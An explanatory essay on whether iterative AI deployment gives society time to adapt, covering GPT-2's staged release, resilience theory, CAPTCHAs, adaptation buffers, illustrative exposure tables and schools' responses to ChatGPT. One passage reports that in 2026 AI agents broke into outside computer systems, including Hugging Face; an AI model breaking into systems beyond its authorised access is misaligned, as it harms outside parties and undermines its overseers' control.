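# Does adapting to weaker AI prepare society for stronger AI?

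## The claim that gradual release gives society time to adapt

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively stronger AI systems to the public and learning from each one before releasing the next. OpenAI argues that this shows engineers how a system behaves with real users, and that it gives everyone else, including teachers, legislators, and the people who patch hospital computers, time to adjust while the systems are still fairly weak. The second claim is bolder because it implies that the ways people adapt to a weak system will still help them when a stronger one arrives.

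OpenAI made this claim most plainly in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans.) The company planned to release successively more powerful systems because "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It argued that this would give policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening and put regulation in place, and let people work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also said it would change its plans if the harms of release came to outweigh the benefits, and that "slowing down may be important to give society enough time to adapt". The essay therefore describes two ways to give society time, early release and deliberate delay, which can conflict.

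Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) based the case for gradual release on a view of how AI progresses. The company had once expected AGI to arrive as a single jump, but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, where each system is practice for the next. Iterative deployment would, among other things, "give society time to adapt to changes". The post also says that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". OpenAI applied this caveat to alignment, the work of getting an AI system to act as people intend, and not to what society learns. But the caveat seems to apply to society too, since a school that rewrites its exam rules around one model is also relying on an earlier model.

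Continuous progress can also be quick. If each system is only somewhat better than the last but a new one appears every couple of months, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law will still be too slow to respond to most of them.

### GPT-2 and the quarrel over it

OpenAI first tried gradual release with GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns from text how to continue it) announced in February 2019. The company feared malicious use, so it held back the full model and published a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, twice as large as the August version, followed some months later.

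OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) lists what the company and its research partners had learned since the model's first release. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of GPT-2's samples. Software for detecting GPT-2's writing reached accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need 99.9% or better. More than five groups told OpenAI they had already replicated the model. By August, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

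The six months are thin evidence that staged release lets society adapt. They produced real knowledge about the hazard, and a few other laboratories copied the approach. But OpenAI's own timeline of the period lists research tools, discussions of publication norms and an appearance before Congress, with no rule changes by schools, platforms or legislatures.

OpenAI revisited the GPT-2 release in 2025, describing it as a product of its old belief in a sudden jump, when it had treated models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who was closely involved in the release, objected publicly. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and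 shared lessons at each one. He suspected that the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before holding a model back.

The 2019 record partly supports both sides. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model and changed this to a "staged release" only in May. The wording of OpenAI's 2025 post also seems to have changed. It now says the company "initially" did not release GPT-2, but that word is missing from the passage as Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. Brundage has the stronger case on motive, however. In its 2019 follow-up, OpenAI expected the problems of large models "to grow, rather than diminish, over time", which suggests it was not waiting for a single leap.

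The disagreement matters because it determines what iterative deployment means. OpenAI later described its handling of GPT-2 as too cautious, whereas Brundage describes the waits between releases, which is when any adapting happens, as part of the method.

### The argument in four steps

Written out, the claim that early release prepares society for stronger AI needs four things to be true:

1. The harms that weak systems cause are small enough to recover from.
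2. Institutions notice those harms and respond.
3. The response lasts.
4. The response works against the next, stronger system.

So far the harms have been small enough for the claim to hold up fairly well, though the margin is shrinking. In 2026 a number of OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks under little supervision, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incidents part of a learning process at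 a conference in November, according to a New York Times report relayed by 凤凰网 in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). He defended iterative deployment, arguing that contact with reality is the only way anyone knows to make the technology safe. The two men mostly agree about what happened but disagree about how long the stakes will stay low enough to learn this way.

It is less certain that institutions notice and respond. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in Tolkien who needs a full day to say hello. OpenAI's own conduct is a small piece of evidence. In September 2026 its head of global affairs endorsed four California bills on AI safety. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explained that the company had not supported some of them before and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities".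 The company changed its mind only after a strong system arrived, though weaker ones had been on sale for years. This is one firm's lobbying position and not the behaviour of a whole society, but OpenAI is the firm that argues gradual release gives society time to adapt.

It remains unclear whether a response to one system will last and whether it will work on the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so slightly. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, wrote in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that finding software flaws is only the capability AI has reached today. He expects another capability, useful to both attackers and defenders, to follow soon and set off its own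 urgent defensive project that overlaps with the first. If he is right, the work done on one danger won't protect against the next, though some of the same people and procedures might help.

A response to weaker AI can fade, or stronger AI can make it ineffective, and either can happen without the other. For example, a company might train its staff to recognise fraudulent emails by their clumsy English. The staff may forget the training within a year, while the emails are still clumsy. Or they may remember it all and still be fooled, because the new emails are fluent. The cases that follow, from school essays to software patches, bear on both possibilities. They measure carry-over, which is how far an adaptation made to a weaker system still works, or speeds up the next adaptation, once a stronger system arrives.

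### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of reducing the harm that AI does. The first is to control which capabilities developers build, who gets access to them and with what safeguards. The second is adaptation, which means changing other things in society so that the same AI, equally widespread, does less harm. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

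To sort the possible measures, they trace a chain that runs from an AI capability being available, through its use, to an initial harm and then to the wider impact. A measure can break the chain at any of three points:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use less likely. Against a criminal who uses AI to write fraudulent emails aimed at particular employees, a company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find.
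- **Defence** accepts that the emails will arrive and makes them less likely to succeed. The company trains its staff, installs warning tools, and lets only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** accepts that the thief gets in and limits what follows. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones.

Their other examples are similar. To counter AI-made election propaganda, a government can criminalise interference, platforms can label or remove fakes, and in an extreme case a country can rerun the vote, as Germany and Malawi have done for other reasons.

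Adapting is then a cycle in which society identifies and forecasts a risk, finds and compares possible responses, and carries out the chosen ones while measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient when it has a strong capacity to run this cycle. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can put solutions in place, and that some damage may be permanent if nobody checks it early. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They therefore recommend staged release, so their paper partly supports OpenAI's position. But their definition measures adaptation at a given level of capability. The slogan about giving society time leaves out the separate question of whether the same measure still works at the next level.

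Other writers use "resilience" more broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, defines it as a society's capacity to resist a shock from AI, absorb it, recover from it, and adapt so that the next one does less damage. The word has that sense from here on. For a biological attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA is resistance, contact tracing is absorption, a stockpile of vaccines is recovery, and stronger international rules are adaptation. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points to a tension between coping, which preserves a system's structure, and adapting, which can mean giving that structure up. A university copes if it polices the take-home essay and adapts if it abolishes the essay, though it then loses some of what the essay was for.

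The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts to adapt "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little concrete evidence of how effective most measures are against AI in particular. The measures in the report's table of examples were all developed for risks unrelated to AI.

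Funding for resilience is also much smaller than investment in AI. The report lists £4 million in seed grants from Britain's AI Security Institute and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more, $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes the pledge covers. Private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone, and Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. The experts' explanation is that everybody benefits from resilience, so nobody in particular wants to pay for it, and AI developers bear only some of the cost when things go wrong. Gradual release may give society time to adapt, but somebody still has to fund the adaptation. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026) proposed indicators for how much individual companies contribute.

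### Resilience as the main defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on resilience than OpenAI does, and for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and that policymakers should make resilience the centre of their strategy even against catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes their view as one of two schools of thought about AI, in which society gets a chance to adapt and ordinary policy tools should work.

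Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect evidence to settle the question soon. They also distrust estimates of the probability, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They argue that governments should therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side turns out to be right. In their view, limiting powerful AI to a few organizations doesn't meet that standard, because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, the cost keeps falling, and a defence that depends on a single chokepoint fails once somebody gets past it.

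Most of what "AI as Normal Technology" recommends would be useful in almost any future, including protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early-warning systems and incident reporting. The paper acknowledges that encouraging competition and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) is different, because it helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper therefore recommends pursuing those measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Part of its resilience programme thus depends on its view of AI being right.

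Kapoor and Narayanan restated the case in May 2026, in a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They argued that open-weight models trail the most capable models by a few months at most, so restrictions can provide only months of delay, which governments should use to strengthen defences. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls such an interval an adaptation buffer. Their precedent is software security, where for years anyone could download automated tools that found flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders adapted to them, partly because they had better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds able to knock major shopping sites offline.

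The precedent is an example of defences keeping up as the tools of attack improved, but it comes from a field with money and specialists. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies have much less of either, and Kapoor and Narayanan list them among the places at real risk. They also observe that attackers don't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. This complicates their own case, because attacks can then advance faster than institutions' defences. They say governments have so far done an underwhelming job of investing in resilience.

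### Asking for more time

During 2026, the companies that sell frontier models began to ask for more than gradual release. In June, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary so that "societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace" (*Built for broad benefit*, 2026). OpenAI used "resilience" broadly in its public policy agenda that month, applying it to schools, workforce transition and deepfakes. By September, Lehane said time was running out to set up safeguards before AI outpaced the institutions responsible for governing it.

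Amodei went further that month and proposed slowing the rate at which companies improve their models. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Working on the alignment risks of those models would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He meant research inside the laboratories, but the comparison also raises a problem for iterative deployment. If researchers could learn so little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, a school board or parliament that built its response around the 2023 models may also have been poorly prepared for later ones. Amodei might answer that rules and habits don't need to track a model's inner workings, and for some adaptations that is surely right.

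On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic, and Lotz (2026) led with that news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require safeguards to be in place before each step up in capability.

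None of this is a rejection of iterative deployment, which Altman had defended less than two weeks earlier, but it suggests that the main advocates of gradual release no longer expect it to provide enough time on its own. Slowing down, which the 2023 essay raised as a possibility near its end, had become a policy request by late 2026. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote that damaging AI incidents might become a persistent problem, in which case a country's capacity to absorb them matters however fast the models improve.

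When Altman and Pachocki explain resilience they reach for the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, licences and crash tests around it. It is a favourable example. A seatbelt relies on the human body and the physics of a sudden stop, which are the same in every model year, so the belt still works when the cars get faster. An adaptation to AI may rely on something that the next system changes. Finding out means putting the same questions to each case:

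- What did the adaptation rely on?
- What happened when a stronger system came?
- What carried over?

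## Why an adaptation may or may not survive stronger AI

A seatbelt protects only the passenger, and only against a sudden stop. Researchers who study how farms, forests and fishing towns withstand disasters call this kind of protection specified resilience. Building it requires first deciding what to protect and against which shocks. General resilience is the capacity to cope with many kinds of shocks, including ones nobody foresaw. The ecologist Carl Folke and colleagues described this distinction in a 2010 paper, reprinted in the Portland State University collection *Community Resilience to Climate Change*.

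Most adaptation to an AI release produces specified resilience, meaning resilience to a particular threat. For example, a bank notices criminals using a new AI system to exploit one of its procedures, and changes that procedure. Whether the change helps against the next system depends on what the new procedure relies on and what the bank gave up to adopt it.

### When protection against one shock weakens protection against others

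Folke and colleagues warned that strengthening part of a system against a particular disturbance can make the system less resilient elsewhere. They drew on the theory of highly optimized tolerance, which holds that systems that become very robust to frequent disturbances necessarily become fragile to rare ones. They gave the example of international travel in Europe, where improvements went increasingly into flying and less into routes by land and water. When an Icelandic volcano spread ash over the continent in 2010, passenger jets could not fly and the travel system had too few alternatives.

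This is partly because money and attention are limited, but also because a system that does one thing well tends to become uniform. Walker, Abel and colleagues, in *General Resilience*, reported on a workshop of five Australian agencies that manage river catchments. In one catchment, the dairy cattle are genetically uniform, and animals, vehicles and people constantly move between farms, so a disease that starts on one farm can threaten the region's whole milk supply. Similarly, if every bank in a country screened its callers with the same AI software, a criminal who learned to fool it at one bank could fool it at all of them.

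People also make plans that assume a protection will hold. According to *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events*, by Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, the tsunami that struck Japan in 2011 was 14 metres high, but the sea walls' designers had expected at most 5.7 metres. Planners had trusted the walls when they decided where to put the nuclear power stations' backup diesel generators.

Specified resilience can still make sense. Carpenter and colleagues point out that there is usually plenty of experience to plan from for well-understood hazards, while building resilience to unknown shocks is far harder and also costs money. They can't give a recipe for general resilience, but they list nine conditions that seem to favour it, including diversity (several ways of doing the same job), modularity (barriers that stop a failure spreading), reserves, monitoring and trust.

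The evidence for such lists is fairly weak. The Australian workshop identified twelve components and ranked them by how strongly participants supported each. The resulting paper describes many of them as hypotheses that may be untestable. So nobody can say how much general resilience a given sum buys, which makes the spending hard to defend in a budget against a measure with a visible target.

The two kinds of resilience don't always compete. The workshop noted that a system operating well inside its known limits also has more slack for surprises. A hospital that keeps spare staff for winter flu, for example, also has them for a cyberattack. General resilience suffers more often from efforts to cut slack. According to Common Dreams' *What Is Resilience?* (2013), most losses of resilience are unintended results of narrow optimization, such as an efficiency drive.

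One advantage of general resilience to AI, which *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* points out, is that nobody needs to list the failures in advance. The paper also records the objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility to people downstream, whom companies then urge to "adjust". That worry seems fair for a town council or a small clinic, which has little spare capacity and no say in what AI companies release next.

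### How an adaptation can carry over

The simplest way for an adaptation to last is to not depend on the AI being weak. The company in the previous section trained its staff to spot fraudulent emails by their clumsy English. If it had also required two people to approve any large payment, after one of them called the supplier on a number already on file, that rule would still work against fluent emails. Nobody would have to judge whether a message was genuine, so the rule would also work against a perfect imitation of the supplier's voice on an incoming call. Stockpiled masks would similarly remain useful, because they filter particles from the air whether a virus came from a bat or from a laboratory where someone had an AI system's help.

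Even the payment rule would fail if the attacker changed the number on file, or if the company handed approvals to AI agents. A measure that withstands one AI capability may still be vulnerable to another, so people have to reassess it as systems gain new ones.

An adaptation can also fail and still leave something useful behind. People who have handled one kind of incident have contacts, records and sometimes legal powers that they lacked before. Barbara Levitt and March (1988) explain in *Organizational Learning*, a review of research, that organizations store what they learn in routines, meaning their rules, procedures, technologies and shared beliefs. These routines can survive considerable staff turnover.

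However, newcomers who learn past lessons through routines don't learn the history behind them. An employee who inherits the rule "be suspicious of bad grammar" may not know that it was based on a guess about the software of 2021, and so may see no reason to drop it.

How quickly memory fades also depends on how often shocks occur. Walker and colleagues suggest that resilience is low just after a shock, because people have used up their savings and goodwill, and falls again after a long quiet spell, as they grow complacent. It is probably highest in between. The workshop gave this claim only its lower level of confidence. If it applies to AI, a release every two months could exhaust institutions, while a release every ten years could let them forget what they had learned.

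The remaining possibility is that the first adaptation fails, leaves no lasting measure, and still makes the next one quicker. There is good evidence for such an effect in factories. Levitt and March describe studies of aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War, in which the labour cost of building an airframe fell steadily as the number already built went up. The pattern is roughly

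C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a)

where C(n) is the cost of the nth airframe and a is a constant that sets how fast people learn. If a is about 0.32, every doubling of output cuts the cost by a fifth.

If societies learned to adapt at that rate and the first adaptation took 18 months, the second would take a little over 14. Even this modest reduction is probably too optimistic, because the aircraft factories made the same product repeatedly. A response to AI-written fraud and a response to AI that finds software flaws have less in common than two bombers from one production line. But much of the time spent adapting goes to tasks that do recur, such as deciding who is in charge and getting a budget.

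### How an adaptation can harden

An adaptation that relies on a flaw in current systems fails when developers fix the flaw, and they usually have commercial reasons to fix it. For example, clumsy prose and arithmetic mistakes annoyed paying customers as well as giving institutions a defence, and fixing such flaws is developers' main work.

One reason an institution may keep a failing measure is what Levitt and March call a competency trap. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses the procedure more and gets better at it. It never gains enough experience with a superior procedure to make it worth using. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

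They say the old procedure is unlikely to survive if the new one is much better. So the trap is most dangerous for a defence that still partly works, since one that fails completely gets replaced. They also say that an organization that chooses quickly among alternatives, settling early on whichever seems to work, is more likely to get stuck, while one that quickly gets better at using a new routine is less likely to. This complicates the advice that institutions should respond to each AI release as fast as they can, because a fast response is often the first one they found.

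Contracts and budgets, like habit, make an adaptation hard to abandon. If a public body has bought five years of detection software, trained its staff to use it and written it into its rules, dropping it takes time and money. *What Is Resilience?* argues that government support too often helps recipients avoid change, and gives the bailout of large banks as an example.

A measure can also persist because it seems to be working when it isn't. Levitt and March describe "superstitious learning", in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions produced which results. This happens easily in very good times, when only an exceptionally bad routine leads to failure, so whatever the organization happens to be doing gets the credit.

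This is a problem for the idea of adapting "while the stakes are relatively low". Low stakes make mistakes less harmful, which is the point of OpenAI's argument, but they also make feedback less informative. If weak AI systems do equally little damage at a hospital with a sensible policy and at one with a useless policy, both hospitals will conclude that their policy works. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar bias in individuals, who tend to underestimate familiar risks and overestimate their control over them. Years of living with harmless chatbots may teach people to deal with chatbots without showing much about whether they are ready for stronger AI.

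The remedy is to test the measure against AI stronger than any now in circulation, as a bank does when it hires people to try to break in. This requires access to stronger systems, or at least the help of someone who has it.

### The CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep automated programs out. Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, developed it in the early 2000s. It openly relied on programs being unable to read distorted letters that people could read. In their 2003 paper, they welcomed either outcome, because the test would keep websites safe or somebody would break it and so solve a hard problem in AI.

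In 2003, soon after text puzzles appeared, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley reported a program that solved 92% of EZ-Gimpy, an early version that Yahoo used. Websites distorted the text more, and text puzzles lasted another decade. In 2014 Google, which ran the popular reCAPTCHA service, announced that its own software could read the hardest of its distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. That year it switched to a tick box, with picture puzzles for visitors it was unsure about. Researchers at Columbia University reported software that solved about 71% of the picture puzzles in 2016, and a team at ETH Zurich reached 100% in 2024.

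By then the puzzle was no longer the main defence. In 2018 Google had released a version that sets no test and instead scores each visit on the visitor's behaviour. Large sites in 2026 rely mostly on such signals, along with the reputation of the visitor's network, hidden browser checks, limits on how often anyone can try, and cryptographic assurances that a visit comes from a genuine phone or computer. Sites keep puzzles mainly as a fallback, because they still slow down the cheapest bots.

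Every form of the test that depended on what machines couldn't do failed when machines learned to do it. The text puzzle also looks like a mild competency trap, because sites spent about ten years refining a test that researchers had beaten in its simplest form in 2003, and the letters became harder for people to read as well.

Much still carried over. Sites had learned to expect bots and to put a checkpoint at the sign-up page, and a few specialist companies ran those checkpoints for other sites. Most sites could replace one form of checkpoint with the next by changing a small piece of code, which made later adaptations much easier than the first. Failures were also manageable, since they usually meant spam or fake accounts that sites could clean up afterwards. The current defences have a drawback that the old ones didn't, because they work by collecting more information about visitors.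 They also face a new difficulty, because AI agents now visit sites on behalf of real customers, and testing whether a visitor is human doesn't settle whether to let such an agent in.

### The adaptation buffer

The people who maintained CAPTCHAs had years between one failure and the next. How much time others will have to adapt depends on how quickly a dangerous capability spreads after it first appears. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* gives the clearest account of the period between a capability's first appearance and its spread.

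She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time. Training them takes enormous computing clusters that only a few organizations own, so governments have some hope of keeping track of them. A fixed-capability target covers one particular ability, such as helping a novice to attack the power grid. This kind gets harder for governments to control over time, because the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop only a couple of years later.

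Toner illustrates this with an imaginary version of nuclear technology in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective. She therefore rejects the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious users indefinitely. She is open to their individual measures, such as better protection of model weights, as part of a broader strategy.

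Her alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, she suggests a large programme to help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, and recovery plans across the economy. For biological attacks, she mentions screening DNA orders, wider disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says that she is not an expert in either field and that these are sketches.

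There are two ways to lengthen a buffer:

- **Delay wide availability.** Companies can keep new models private for a time, and developers of open-weight models can release equivalents months or years later. Toner supports this much "nonproliferation".
- **See the capability coming earlier.** Companies can run trials that measure how much a model helps people with, say, the steps of making a biological weapon. If the results show that a dangerous ability is close, preparation can start before any model has it.

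Toner acknowledges that the strategy could be overwhelmed. If several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic upheaval and international crises, she says, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could outpace the defence if infrastructure proves very difficult to overhaul or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. She limits the argument to misuse by people and has much less confidence that adapting would work against AI takeover.

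Some researchers hope to use each generation of AI to defend against the one before it. Toner thinks this can help in some cases and treats it as one part of using the buffer well. A frontier model may find the flaws in a hospital's software, but hospital staff still have to install the fixes.

### How long the buffer is now

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of the time available to adapt. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, also for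 cyber capabilities.

The lag is shorter on a broader measure. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability, which combines many tests. In late 2025 it had estimated three months. These figures don't suggest that the lag is vanishing, but they are short compared with the time most public bodies take to act.

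Toner's buffer can be longer or shorter than the lag. It starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be well before any company sells it. The buffer also grows because laboratories have unreleased models that are ahead of the public ones, and because few individuals own the hardware that the largest open-weight models need. But a criminal who can trick a closed model into helping doesn't have to wait for an open one. A warning adds nothing to the buffer if the people who could prepare never hear of it or don't believe it.

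### An illustrative calculation

The relation between buffers and carry-over is easier to see with numbers. Those below are invented for the purpose and estimate nothing. Exposure here means the time during which a dangerous capability is widely available and society has not finished adapting to it:

exposure = adaptation time − buffer, or zero if the buffer is longer

Suppose adapting to one capability takes 18 months and the buffer is 12, so society is exposed for 6 months. Then a second capability arrives with a buffer of only 9 months.

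| Case | Adaptation time (months) | Buffer (months) | Exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First capability | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Second, with no carry-over | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Second, if earlier work halves the time | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Second, if old measures must first be undone | 22 | 9 | 13 |

The last row is a numerical example of the competency trap. The institution spends four extra months cancelling contracts, retraining staff or repealing a rule before it can start on what it needs, and ends up worse off than one that had never adapted.

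Society has to cut its adaptation time by a sixth, from 18 months to 15, to be exposed for no longer than the first time. To avoid exposure entirely, it has to cut the time in half, to 9 months. The factory learning rate mentioned above, a fifth for each doubling, would bring adaptation time to about 14.4 months and leave 5.4 months of exposure. If the buffer were as short as the 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI measured in October, an 18-month adaptation with no carry-over would leave society exposed for 11 to 12 months.

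The table assumes that the second effort can start on time, which may be optimistic. Suppose people first see the second capability coming in month 12, but the only team that can respond is busy with the first one until month 18. The second capability is widely available by month 21, and the team finishes its response in month 36. With no carry-over from the first effort, exposure lasts 15 months, instead of the 9 it would have lasted if the team had started in month 12. Toner's fear of several threats at once is partly a fear of this kind of delay.

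Exposure measures time, not damage. A society that has done two-thirds of the work of adapting is probably safer than one that hasn't started. A month of exposure to a stronger system may also do more harm than a year of exposure to a weak one. The calculation also treats the buffer as given, but the companies' release decisions may help determine it.

### Does releasing AI use up the time it is supposed to provide?

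Scott Alexander raised this objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten within days of OpenAI's 2023 essay. He argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because they attract money and rivals, which speeds up progress and makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. He thought the shift was somewhat overdone, but taken at face value, it cut the time to prepare from twenty years to eight.

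Alexander also noticed that the argument for gradual release doesn't support how quickly OpenAI was releasing its systems. Somebody who wanted society to adapt step by step would release one system, wait until people had fully adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had put out ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was planning GPT-4 for the following months. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

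The usual reply is that holding systems back only leads to a larger jump later. Alexander gave a version of this argument himself, though he stressed that he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. In his version, if researchers do little work now, easy improvements in methods will go undiscovered while computers keep getting better. A later system could then find them all at once and go from somewhat smarter than people to vastly smarter before anyone noticed. If researchers find the improvements now, further progress has to wait for bigger computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide.

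Two other arguments support the same conclusion. One is that time is more useful once systems are strong enough to be worth studying, so a careful company should keep its lead over its rivals and use it at the end. Amodei's later remark about slowing down in 2023 is similar. The other is that an early scare, from a system that does real but limited harm, could prompt a serious response years before it was most needed.

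Alexander doubted all three. A lead helps only a company that can keep it, and rivals had matched OpenAI's language models and image generators within months. Alignment researchers told him they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. The plan also requires companies that are racing now to become careful later, when their products are most valuable.

The reply about a larger jump is strong against a company developing ever better systems in secret and releasing only the last one, and Alexander grants that gradual release is better than that. The reply is much weaker against slower development, since a slower series of releases can be just as gradual. The worry about undiscovered improvements does apply to slower development, but it depends on how much progress comes from ideas and how much from computers, which people dispute. Those who expect a sudden jump for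 technical reasons don't think continuous release would smooth it out.

In the table's terms, early release helps if it shortens the next adaptation by more than it shortens the time available. If releasing the first system cut the time available from 12 months to 9, it had to make the second adaptation more than 3 months quicker to help. Neither Alexander nor OpenAI gives a measurement of either effect.

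A company can get some of the benefit of releasing a model without releasing it, by publishing its test results or lending it to the people who defend hospitals and power grids. This gives people warning while putting less pressure on competitors than a release would. But people often don't act on a warning about a system they have never used. OpenAI reconsidered the California safety bills only after capabilities had jumped, even though it had the test results before anyone else.

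## Schools and universities changing how they assess students

ChatGPT reached students in late November 2022, in the middle of a school term, so teachers had no time to prepare for it. Schools and universities have adapted several times since then, each time to the AI available at that point. The stakes were low in OpenAI's sense, since giving a student a mark for work done by AI doesn't endanger lives.

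### Bans and detectors

In January 2023 New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices. The block did not stop students from using it on their phones or for homework, and the city dropped it in May.

Other schools turned to software that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. OpenAI released one such detector at the end of January 2023. In the company's own tests, it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, which was far below the 99.9% standard from its GPT-2 work.

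The bar is so high because most of the essays a detector checks were not written by AI. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, surveyed 1,054 full-time undergraduates in late 2025, according to the recruitment site AcademicJobs. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) reports that 95% of the students used AI in their studies and 94% used it to help with assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into what they handed in. Two years earlier, 53% had used AI for assessments, according to Goodman's *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (2026).

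Suppose that 120 essays in a batch of 1,000 contain text straight from a chatbot. This is only an illustration, because the survey counts students, not essays. The first row uses OpenAI's figures for its 2023 detector, and the other two use invented figures.

| Detector | AI essays caught, of 120 | Human essays flagged, of 880 | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 26%, wrongly flags 9% | 31 | 79 | 72% |
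| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 96 | 9 | 8% |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 120 | 1 | Under 1% |

Even the last detector would wrongly flag many assessments at a large university. According to the University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework*, students there submitted over 2.2 million assessments in 2024. If the university scanned them all, one false alarm in a thousand would mean roughly 2,000 wrongful flags a year. Flags are also hard to check because, unlike a plagiarised essay, a chatbot's essay has no copied source for a teacher to find.

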